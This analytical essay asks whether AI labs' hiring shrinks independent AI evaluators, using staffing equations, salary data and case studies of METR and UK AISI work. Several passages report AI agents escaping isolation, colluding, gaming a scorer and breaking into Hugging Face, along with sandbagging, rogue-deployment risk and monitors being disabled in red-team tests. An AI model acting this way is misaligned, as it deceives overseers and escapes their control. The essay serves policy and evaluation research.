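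The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) opened in January 2026 with $7.5 million. Its founder is Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, the nonprofit Halcyon Futures and some current and former employees of AI companies. AVERI works on how audits should be done and does not plan to carry them out itself, so it will add to evaluation capacity only if others use its methods.

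These groups have two weaknesses that the labs' hiring did not cause. They depend on a small group of donors, some of whom made money from AI, and they have no legal right to see anything a lab wants to keep private.

The AI Office might help with the second. It is planning a workshop in January 2027 on embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside a lab with much the same access as an employee. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should qualify for this work, how long it should last and what the evaluators may publish. Article 92 already allows the office to appoint independent experts, so it could appoint people from these nonprofits without hiring them.

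### Countries with no institute

Kenya was the only African country among the network's founders, and it joined without a testing institute. No Latin American country was a founder. Governments without an institute learn about a new model's dangers mainly from the company that built it and from whatever foreign evaluators publish. When CAISSI stopped publishing, these governments lost one of those sources and had no say in the decision.

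Relying on companies for information can leave even a powerful regulator badly informed. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

Researchers in Nairobi or São Paulo can do some testing themselves. The evaluation software Inspect is free, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run an open-weight model, whose internal parameters are public. AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A university group could therefore study abilities close to those of the best closed models from about half a year earlier, including in Portuguese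 or Kiswahili. The group could not examine a new closed model until the company released it, and even then it would usually see only the public version with its safeguards on.

Some of these countries also have regulators that oversee part of what AI companies do. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilian users' posts, then lifted the ban the following month after Meta agreed to changes. The authority could act because the case concerned personal data, but data protection law would not have let it find out whether a model could help someone attack a hospital's network.

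## Whether hiring by labs shrinks the evaluators' staff

Headcounts like McAleese's measure how many people work somewhere on a given date. The second premise, that the labs' hiring leaves evaluators with fewer or less skilled staff, is about how many people join and leave each year. If ten testers leave a public institute for labs in one year and eight lab researchers join it, the institute's gross loss to the labs is ten people and its net loss is two.

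The drain depends on how many staff the institute would have had if the labs had hired less, which neither figure measures. The institute has lost far more than two people if another twenty graduates took lab jobs but would otherwise have joined it, and fewer if most of the ten leavers would otherwise have gone to a bank. Growth doesn't rule out a drain. AISI had about 90 technical staff in August 2025 and now has over 100, but it might have reached 130 without competition from the labs.

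### A simple model of the evaluators' staff

A little algebra helps to keep these effects apart. Let E be the number of people who work for evaluators. Each year T people finish training in AI safety, and a share s of them join evaluators, which brings in sT people. The labs have L safety staff, and a share r of them move to evaluators each year, which brings in another rL. Evaluators lose a share q of their own staff each year, to labs or to anything else. Over a year, then:

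change in E = sT + rL − qE

Staff numbers settle when arrivals equal departures, which happens at:

E = (sT + rL) / q

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people finish training each year and 15% of them (30) join evaluators. Another 8 come from the labs, which have 400 safety staff and lose 2% of them to evaluators each year. If evaluators lose 25% of their staff a year, their total settles at 38 / 0.25 = 152. If the labs then hire harder, so that only 10% of trainees (20) join evaluators and evaluators lose 35% of their staff a year, the total falls to 28 / 0.35 = 80.

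| What the labs do (imaginary numbers) | s | q | People joining evaluators each year | Evaluators' staff in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire at the original rate | 0.15 | 0.25 | 38 | 152 |
| Hire more trainees | 0.10 | 0.25 | 28 | 112 |
| Hire more of the evaluators' staff | 0.15 | 0.35 | 38 | 109 |
| Hire more of both | 0.10 | 0.35 | 28 | 80 |

When labs hire more trainees, they harm evaluators' staffing about as much as when they hire more of the evaluators' own staff, but the loss is much harder to see. A graduate who goes straight to a lab never resigns from an institute, and appears in the institute's records only if it made the graduate an offer.

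Counting resignations can even make a worsening situation look like an improvement. In the first row of the table, 38 people leave evaluators each year (25% of 152). In the last row, only 28 do (35% of 80), because there are fewer people left to resign.

The fall also takes several years. Starting from 152, the evaluators would have about 127 staff after one year, 110 after two and 100 after three. To get back to 152 while the labs kept hiring at the higher rate, the field would have to train about 450 people a year instead of 200. Alternatively, the share of lab staff who move to evaluators would have to rise from 2% to about 8% a year, or 33 people out of 400. The second option might be better, since people from labs bring experience that new graduates lack.

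The equation assumes that evaluators can employ everyone who wants to join. An institute with a fixed number of posts and a long queue of applicants would replace anyone who left for a lab with the next applicant. Its headcount would end up the same, but it would lose skill and have a vacancy for some months. The equation also counts a new graduate and a research director as one person each, and it holds T fixed, although the prospect of a lab job may draw people into training.

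It also leaves out recruits from other professions. In August 2026, METR advertised a job, *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, that involves working inside labs for up to several weeks at a time, investigating incidents and attacking the labs' monitoring systems. Applicants need experience of severe security incidents from start to finish, which people get in the security industry rather than on a safety fellowship.

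### What labs and evaluators pay

Pay is the most obvious reason for trainees to prefer labs and for evaluators' staff to quit, and recent job advertisements give a fair idea of the gap. In Britain, the AI Security Institute advertised for researchers to attack the safeguards of frontier models (*Misuse Red Team*), and Anthropic advertised for someone to run AI safety experiments in London (*Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*). The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, wanted a research engineer for a year. In San Francisco, Anthropic (2026) also advertised its alignment role, and OpenAI wanted a researcher to work on reducing frontier risks.

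| Employer | Place | Advertised yearly salary |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | UK | £45,505–£51,241 |
| AI Security Institute | London | £65,000–£145,000 |
| Anthropic | London | £260,000–£370,000 |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | $295,000–$445,000 |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | $350,000–$500,000 |
| METR | Berkeley | $402,048–$578,583 |

In London, the lowest salary at Anthropic is 1.8 times the highest at AISI. AISI also pays a 28.97% pension contribution, but only on base salary, so it adds about £21,600 at the top level and closes little of the gap. The gap has been growing. At the start of 2026, Anthropic advertised the London job at £250,000 to £270,000 plus equity, and by June the top of the range had risen to £370,000.

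However, few people can choose between these two jobs. Anthropic told London applicants that it was prioritizing its San Francisco teams and that they might not hear back unless they were an unusually strong fit. Anthropic's pay therefore mainly threatens AISI's ability to keep its strongest researchers, who are also the hardest to replace.

AISI has already had to pay more than normal public salaries to compete with the labs. Its lowest base salary is £39,850, less than the Alan Turing Institute's, and its highest is £74,605, but it adds a "technical allowance" of £25,150 to £70,395. Even when nobody leaves, this competition means the British government can hire fewer people on the same budget than it could at ordinary civil-service rates.

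METR has gone much further, and promises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs" in its *Careers*. Its advertised range is higher than those for the two safety jobs in San Francisco. The jobs are different, so METR may not pay more for the same work, but a well-funded nonprofit can match a lab's salary. It can then afford fewer people, since the midpoint of METR's range would pay for two and a half researchers at AISI's top rate.

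No evaluator can match the labs' stock-based pay, and nonprofits and government institutes have no shares to give. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. That is about three times the midpoint of METR's salary range. A few very large grants can raise such an average, so a typical safety researcher may get much less.

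Owning shares can also discourage a researcher from leaving a lab to evaluate it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, so a researcher who left Anthropic to assess it would have to give up existing shares as well as future ones. But a researcher who has already sold shares can afford a lower salary. Fortune expected a stock-market listing to turn thousands of OpenAI employees into multimillionaires, and some of them might then prefer to work for an evaluator.

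Besides money, top researchers care about computing power, influence over what a company builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. AISI can offer some of this. It advertises early access to several unreleased models, ample computing power and freedom from product pressure.

### Moves between labs and evaluators

At least two researchers have moved from AISI to OpenAI. Tomek Korbak worked at AISI on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and on AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its users. He now monitors AI agents for misbehaviour at OpenAI, according to MATS's *Tomek Korbak*. Ollie Matthews was on AISI's control team and is now on OpenAI's alignment team, according to MATS. Both worked on control, and losing two people from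 one specialism can hurt an institute more than losing two from different ones.

But Korbak had worked at Anthropic before joining AISI. A record of departures alone would show that AISI lost a researcher to a lab, but not that it had first gained that researcher from another lab.

Several people have moved the other way, from labs to evaluators or independent research. Jade Leung was governance lead at OpenAI before becoming AISI's chief technology officer, and in August 2025 also became the prime minister's AI adviser (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, 2025). Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. Josh Engels, who had worked on Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team (MATS, *Joshua Engels (Josh)*), left for independent safety research at about the same time (International Business Times, *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic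 And Google*, 2026).

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that politicians will not restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies can see the frontier, and wants to show that independent checks are possible. Benton does not mention pay as a reason for leaving. Benton also says that former colleagues are terrified by the systems they are building, and that many safety researchers feel trapped in a race. If that is right, more of them may follow, and r would rise even if evaluators' pay stayed the same.

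Geoffrey Irving's career shows why sorting researchers into "inside the labs" and "outside the labs" is too crude to track evaluators' staffing. Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI in December 2023, started work there in April 2024 and rose to chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving announces a return to California for family reasons and plans to start an alignment research nonprofit there. AISI is losing one of its most senior people, but not to a lab. Evaluators as a group also lose some capacity, because alignment research is a different job from testing models, though Irving will continue to advise AISI.

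When Irving left DeepMind, Irving thought that most of the safety work worth doing fitted better inside a lab, with its deeper access to models and its scale. Irving now calls that "a bad take" and blames the "blinders" of having worked in a lab. Some experiments do need a lab's resources, but safety teams inside companies tend to pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and independent groups might find others that work. If more lab researchers come to agree, evaluators will find it easier to recruit them, but will have to compete with independent research groups.

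Some ties between a lab and an evaluator involve no change of employer. Paul Christiano joined the board and the safety and security committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. The foundation's announcement suggests that Christiano still works at the US government's testing centre. The new roles may take up some of Christiano's time, but a count of people changing jobs would not include them.

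Many of the best-known job moves in AI do not involve evaluators. Axios reports that Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic, and Lilian Weng returned to OpenAI from the startup Thinking Machines. Such moves show how hard the labs compete with one another, but they do not change the size of evaluators' staff unless a lab fills the vacancy by hiring from an evaluation institute.

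Counting each move separately, Korbak, Leung, Benton and Irving went from a lab to an evaluator, and Korbak and Matthews went from an evaluator to a lab. These four moves to evaluators and two to labs don't show that evaluators are gaining staff overall, because the list covers only a handful of people over nearly three years. It also probably misses far more people who went to labs than people who left them, since someone who leaves a lab with a warning about human extinction gets news coverage, while a move from an institute to a lab may appear only on a profile page.

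### Where newly trained researchers go

The share of trainees who join evaluators should be easier to measure, because training programmes keep in touch with their former fellows. MATS trained 446 people in four years. It says about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded a startup in the field. But the 80% includes safety jobs at both OpenAI and AISI, so it doesn't show what share joined evaluators.

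An earlier survey has the same problem, because MATS did not publish a breakdown by employer. In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four programmes told MATS what they were doing. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, 29% did alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) worked on making models more capable. So very few of those who replied had abandoned safety. At least one had gone to a lab, and wrote of pausing a doctorate to join Anthropic, partly to build up savings.

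MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and published columns for "AI safety org" and "frontier lab", but these can't be read as shares of employers because they overlap. In the latest cohort, 94% of 18 respondents appear in the first column and 100% in the second. Across all 106 people in the analysis, the figures are about 95% and 81%, so most people must be in both columns. The written summary puts the share at safety organisations at only "50–80%+", which doesn't match the table. MATS also warns that respondents were disproportionately successful alumni.

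MATS trains people who go on to work for evaluators as well as labs. Its alumni include Joseph Bloom, who leads a team at AISI, and Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* quotes Hobbhahn as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". His mentor on the programme was Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, so a lab employee helped to train the founder of one of the main independent evaluators. Staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI also mentor fellows, and AISI and METR would have fewer trained applicants if the labs stopped letting their staff mentor.

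The supply of trainees is growing quickly. About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 programme, and it made around 120 offers. MATS says it now runs three fellowships a year, so with about 120 people in each, it could train about 360 a year. With so many applicants, evaluators are unlikely to run out of junior candidates, even if the labs take most of the best ones.

Senior staff are harder to replace, because a ten-week or twelve-week fellowship does not produce a research director. Irving's farewell essay invites experienced readers to apply for Irving's job. The equation's assumption that candidates are scarce is reasonable at this level, and each one who chooses a lab is a real loss to evaluators.

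### Professors and doctoral students

Universities train many of the people whom labs and evaluators hire, so companies could also shrink the evaluators' staff by hiring professors. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies had also increased their hiring of AI professors eightfold since 2006. The 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index gives a similar figure for new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2022, with 71% going to industry and 20% staying in academia. In 2011, each share was around 41%.

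These figures are old, and most of the labs' growth came after them. "Industry" is also a broad category that includes banks, carmakers, chip companies and even commercial evaluators such as Irregular. The trend shows that universities compete with companies for AI researchers and usually lose, but many of the people they lost would never have tested models for danger.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Gofman and Jin tracked AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018, and the companies that students from those universities later founded. Students at universities that had lost professors started fewer AI companies and raised less money for them. The effect was significant for tenured professors, professors at top universities and specialists in deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models.

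Universities that lose professors may be in decline for other reasons, which would also hurt their students. Gofman and Jin tested for this and concluded that unobserved shocks to the city or the university were unlikely to explain the result. They favor the explanation that students learned less about AI after the professors left.

If the same holds for safety research, a lab that hires a professor today reduces T some years later, when the students the professor would have taught finish their degrees. But starting a company is very different from joining an evaluator, and safety researchers can now learn through fellowships as well as at universities. A professor who moves to a lab and mentors several MATS fellows a year might even train more people than before. The study is better evidence that losing senior people does delayed damage than of how large that damage is in AI safety.

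### Data that would measure the drain

In August, Fortune (2026) reported on a firm's data showing that Google DeepMind was losing staff to rival labs and startups. Someone could do the same kind of analysis for AISI, METR, Apollo Research and the AI Office to measure the gross and net flows of staff between these evaluators and the labs.

Evaluators could provide better figures if each published annually how many staff it had at the start of the year, where its recruits came from and where departing staff went, with senior staff counted separately. They would also need to record which jobs people took after turning down an offer, or the figures would leave out graduates who go straight to labs. Reporting how long each post stood empty would help to separate a shortage of candidates from a shortage of money, because an institute that fills its posts in a month but has no budget for more has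 enough applicants, even if labs pay more.

MATS could ask its alumni to name one main employer and sort the answers into labs, evaluators and everyone else. It could also ask those at labs what they would have done if no lab had made them an offer. People are not very reliable about choices they never faced, but their answers would give some early evidence of whether they would otherwise have worked for evaluators.

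A stronger test would compare places or periods in which the labs' hiring differed for reasons unrelated to evaluators. For example, when a lab opens an office in a new city, researchers could check whether evaluators there lose more staff, or take longer to hire, than evaluators elsewhere. Gofman and Jin were able to compare many universities in this way, but there are so few large evaluators that one chief scientist resigning for family reasons could change the result.

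## Whether staff, access, money or legal power is the limit

An institute that loses ten testers to a lab may still complete every evaluation it had planned if companies were going to give it access to only two models that year. So even if the labs' hiring shrinks the evaluators' staff, the third premise, that staffing limits evaluation, needs to be tested separately.

### Inputs that can replace each other and inputs that can't

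Some inputs to an evaluation can replace one another. If reading a set of transcripts takes 600 hours, three people can do it in five weeks or six people in half that time, and an AI model could take over part of the reading. Every extra person speeds up the work. Other inputs are all necessary at once, since a hundred testers can learn very little about a model that none of them can run. Where an evaluation needs staff, access and computing power together, the scarcest of the three sets the total:

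evaluations per year = min(staff, access, computing power)

Each input here is the number of evaluations it would allow if the other two were unlimited. Economists call this a Leontief function, after Wassily Leontief.

Suppose an institute has enough staff for 12 evaluations a year and enough computing power for 8, but companies give it access to only 4 models before release.

| What changes (imaginary numbers) | Staff | Access | Computing power | Evaluations per year |
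|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| The institute doubles its staff | 24 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Labs hire away a third of its staff | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Companies show it 10 models | 12 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Companies show it 10 models and it doubles its computing power | 12 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| The same, but labs hire away a third of its staff | 8 | 10 | 16 | 8 |

With access to 4 models, the institute does 4 evaluations a year whether it doubles its staff or loses a third of them. Once it has access to 10 models and enough computing power, it does 2 fewer evaluations a year if it loses a third of its staff.

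Money and legal power are not in the formula because they work through the other inputs. Money pays for staff and computing power, and legal power can force a company to give access. A rich nonprofit with no legal right to access may be in the second row of the table, while a regulator with strong powers and few staff can get access but lacks the people to use it.

Real evaluations are less rigid than the formula, because skilled testers can learn something even with limited access to a model, and better access saves them time. The number of evaluations also doesn't measure how much an evaluator can conclude from each one, which depends heavily on the kind of access.

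### What each level of access lets an evaluator conclude

| What the evaluator gets | What it can find out |
|---|---|
| The public model, with safeguards on | What an ordinary user can do with the model, but only after release |
| An unreleased model, with safeguards off | Roughly how capable the model is, in time to affect the release |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether the model cheated or deliberately did badly |
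| The model's weights (the numbers that training produces) | What further training could bring out, and whether another team can repeat a test exactly |
| Company records, internal systems and staff | How the company uses the model itself, and whether its safety claims are right |

An evaluator with access only to the public model can prove that a dangerous ability exists but can hardly prove that it doesn't. A refusal may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the safeguards worked, and someone may later find a way around them.

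Even a tester with access to an unreleased model can be misled if the model does badly on purpose. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and it also exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says those answers raised METR's confidence that the test results were not misleading. This form of access takes a company little effort to provide. A few honest answers can tell testers things they would struggle to learn by experiment, though the testers have to trust the company.

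Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, said in October that reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Without the weights, a second evaluator may be unable to find out whether the first one made a mistake.

Some questions are about the company, and testing a model can't answer them. For example, nobody could learn from the public version of Claude how well Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. In 2026 a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the monitoring software by playing the part of a misbehaving agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. METR's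 *Progress Report March* (2026) concludes that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat.

Records also let an evaluator check a company's argument. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered the danger of AI taking over AI research and relied heavily on unpublished evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), this included internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey of how staff used the models. METR (2026) saw some of that evidence and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections included the survey's sample size and framing. An expert can often spot such faults from a summary of the results, so good staff help an evaluator even when its access is poor.

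### The assessment at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. The staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

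So a very small team was enough to reach an important finding, but outsiders lack a way to check it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers, which is a serious concern for anyone worried about the pace of AI. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Twenty more METR researchers would have seen the same evidence and been equally unable to publish it.

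Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. More staff would not have restored the check either.

Access explains less of METR's uncertainty about the speed-up itself. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain. Those researchers had full access and many more colleagues, so the limit here was the state of the science. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, considers this a general problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment tests mean only that training taught a model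 to game them. Evaluators can't buy the missing methods because researchers still have to invent them, so a shortage of talent today may limit what any evaluator can find out several years from now.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, later asked Anthropic for the unredacted text, and the company refused on 4 December. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, broadly agreed with METR's findings in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White also accepted that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company keeps under review. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material but does not stop Anthropic from showing it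 to the committee in confidence. Anthropic has until 11 December to answer.

Byrne's letter is a request and threatens no penalty. The EU's AI Office would be in a stronger position because it can fine a company for withholding information about a model. That power could get the office access but leave it limited by talent, because it is short of staff and would need people who could make sense of evidence that puzzled both METR and Anthropic.

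Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR has too few people and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The complaint about numbers is fair if METR is supposed to supervise Anthropic continuously, as officials do in some banks. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. That is about one for every 880 people at the company. But hiring more evaluators would answer only one of the three objections, because Anthropic could send a larger team home just as easily.

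To assess Anthropic's August risk report, METR needed both access to a private version and staff skilled enough to disagree with it. The staff agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A reader would not have learned that from the private version alone.

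### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

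The investigators had too little access at first. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of what agents had done and thought, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, using a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. Some of these it had already shared. The team could then trace well over 95% of the relevant messages to agents in its data. Computing power was also limited, though OpenAI raised the amount the team's AI tools could process from 40 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute to 180 million and then 400 million.

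By then the team had far more material than it could read. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and 65,000 hours in total, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. The team's three people had six days, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, and METR says this makes it less sure of its findings.

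This is the clearest case in which staff were the limit. Six investigators could have checked about twice as many of the AI agents' claims as three, though no evaluator could hire enough people to read everything. Three investigators with twelve days could have done the same, because extra time could substitute for extra staff here. But how long the team stayed depended on OpenAI's invitations.

OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded its own investigation, its plans for fixing the problem and the agents' later break-in to its infrastructure. A larger team would have had the same scope. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes. The investigators knew that an unwelcome report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. METR admits that this concern affected some judgement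 calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Investigators with a legal right to return would have had less reason for that concern.

### Four companies at once, and a test built in advance

METR had broader access earlier in the year. In a pilot from 16 February to 16 March, it tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and collected private information about how the companies used them. It was assessing the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

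METR says the depth of access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), the companies decided which private evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text mentions it. In November, METR gave a similar assurance but also had to disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the most informative evidence. METR's redaction statement for the pilot mentions nothing on that scale, so readers probably had more evidence to check in May than in November. The companies' decisions explain that difference better than METR's staffing does.

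METR does not seem to have been short of recruits, either. It told its supporters in the middle of the year that strong interest from candidates and generous donations had let it hire excellent researchers, some from top PhD programmes. METR has reason to sound successful when writing to donors, and it pays far more than a government can. But if its account is right, an evaluator with enough money and a good reputation can hire talented researchers despite competition from the labs. METR's pilot covered four companies because only four took part, and more staff would not have let it test the internal models of a company that stayed out.

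The UK institute's test of December 2026 was limited by skilled labour instead. Both Astra models broke into the test network, Zero Energy, on every run that finished. OpenAI had supplied the models with their safeguards off, and the computing was cheap, but building the network had taken months of skilled work.

That work also has to be redone as models improve. Once a model succeeds every time, the test can no longer measure how much better the next model is, except by how quickly or cheaply it breaks in. The institute will then need a harder network, so its need for skilled builders grows with the models' abilities even if its access to them stays the same.

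### AI agents as evaluators

A shortage of evaluators would matter less if AI agents could do their work. Agents already do a good deal of it, and METR says that without them it would have been completely infeasible to investigate the Hugging Face attack in the time available. Free software also helps. METR has released Hawk, its system for running evaluations on a very large scale, and at least one government unit uses it.

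How far this can go depends on how much of the work still needs a person. Call that share h, and suppose AI makes the rest k times faster. Output then rises by a factor of:

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

If people must do half the work and AI does the other half ten times faster, output rises to 1.8 times its original level. If people must do only a fifth, it rises to about 3.6 times. Even infinitely fast AI could raise output to at most 2 times the original level in the first case and 5 times in the second. A reader responding to Kwa (2026), an analysis of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, similarly argued that faster coding can at most double programmers' output if they spend half their time on other necessary work.

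The human part of evaluation is mostly judgement, which is also where the agents in the Hugging Face investigation did worst. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to follow and often did not highlight the most important findings. One missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. In a pilot earlier in the year, METR also found that agents were much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary than at large programming jobs whose results are easy to check. Newer models are considerably stronger, so these particular faults may not last.

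The problem of trust will be harder to solve. METR's analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one failed to make clear that a plainly malicious action was malicious. METR caught none of them lying but could not rule it out, and it worried that reading about agents that worked together against the rules might encourage the analysis agents to do the same. An evaluator could repeat some of the analysis with another company's model and compare the results. This would catch some errors, but not those that both models make, and people would still have to decide which model was right when the results differed.

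Using AI agents saves an evaluator staff time, but it can also make the evaluator more dependent on the labs. Most of the attacking agents ran on an internal OpenAI model that METR could not have bought, and a lab's own reviewers can use such models months before anyone outside. OpenAI, the company under investigation, also gave METR the roughly $400,000 of computing its analysis used, along with versions of Sol without some of the usual safeguards. An evaluator that had to buy the computing itself would need a lot of money, since $400,000 is about the lowest yearly salary METR advertises for a researcher, and 25 such investigations would use up the US testing centre's entire annual budget.

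Evaluators also have more to test when they assess agents. According to EconoTimes, Solaiman said that a weaker model with better surrounding software can outperform a stronger one, so testing the model alone may miss what the whole system can do. She added that assessing a complete agent is still expensive.

### Where a loss of staff does the most harm

In these cases, staff became the limit once a company had given evaluators access. So the evaluators with the best access, such as METR and the UK institute, lose the most when someone leaves for a lab, and their people's experience with unreleased models probably makes them especially attractive to the labs. A university group that can use only public models would gain more from testing a model before release than from a new recruit. A recruit could still do useful work there, such as developing the measurement methods that Cotra finds missing.

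Access also depends on staff more than the formula suggests. Anthropic lists expertise in assessing frontier models as something evaluators need, and a company has little reason to let in people who could not understand what they saw. An institute that loses its best-known testers might therefore get fewer invitations, and its records would show a lack of access when the cause was a lack of talent. New legal powers would make this loss of access less likely. They would also open more models and records to evaluators, so the same number of resignations would leave more possible evaluations undone than it does now.

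Evaluators could show which limit they face by reporting which resources go unused. An institute whose testers spend weeks waiting for a model is short of access, while one that turns down models or leaves transcripts unread is short of staff. Each institute could publish once a year how many models it requested, received and had to decline.

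## Whether lab staff and former lab staff can judge labs independently

A tester who leaves a public institute for a lab may keep testing that lab's models, with better access than before. The fourth premise is that this internal testing can't replace independent scrutiny.

### Four kinds of independence

People who judge a company can depend on it for their job, money, information or future career. Any one of these ties can bias their judgement on its own.

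| Independence of | How it fails | Someone who lacks only this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The company can dismiss the person or close the team | A lab researcher who has sold all shares, may publish anything and will retire next year |
| Money | The person gains when the company does well, or the company pays for the work | A former employee who works for a public institute but kept company shares |
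| Information | The company decides what the person sees or may publish | A nonprofit tester who sees only the transcripts that the company selects |
| Career prospects | The person hopes that the company will offer a job later | A civil servant with full legal access and no shares who would like to work at the lab |

METR's work at Anthropic was independent in some respects but not others. METR employed the staff and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but Anthropic decided what the staff could publish. Jobs and shareholdings are fairly easy to disclose, so a rule can cover them, as Anthropic's ban on evaluators owning its equity does. A tester's hopes for the next job are harder to cover because nobody can inspect them.

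### What lab staff can do, and what can stop them

Lab staff can examine a model during training, when faults are easiest to fix, and they can delay its release. In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached the company's critical threshold, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Outside evaluators also rely on staff to explain a company's systems, so a good contact inside a lab can save them days.

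Shares are the most obvious thing holding these people back, but the risk of losing them probably matters more than a fall in their price. A researcher might have $3 million in shares, half of which the company will hand over only if the researcher stays. If publishing a damaging finding lowers the price by 2%, the researcher loses $60,000. If publishing also carries a one-in-five chance of dismissal, the expected loss from the shares not yet received is $300,000, which selling the other half would not reduce.

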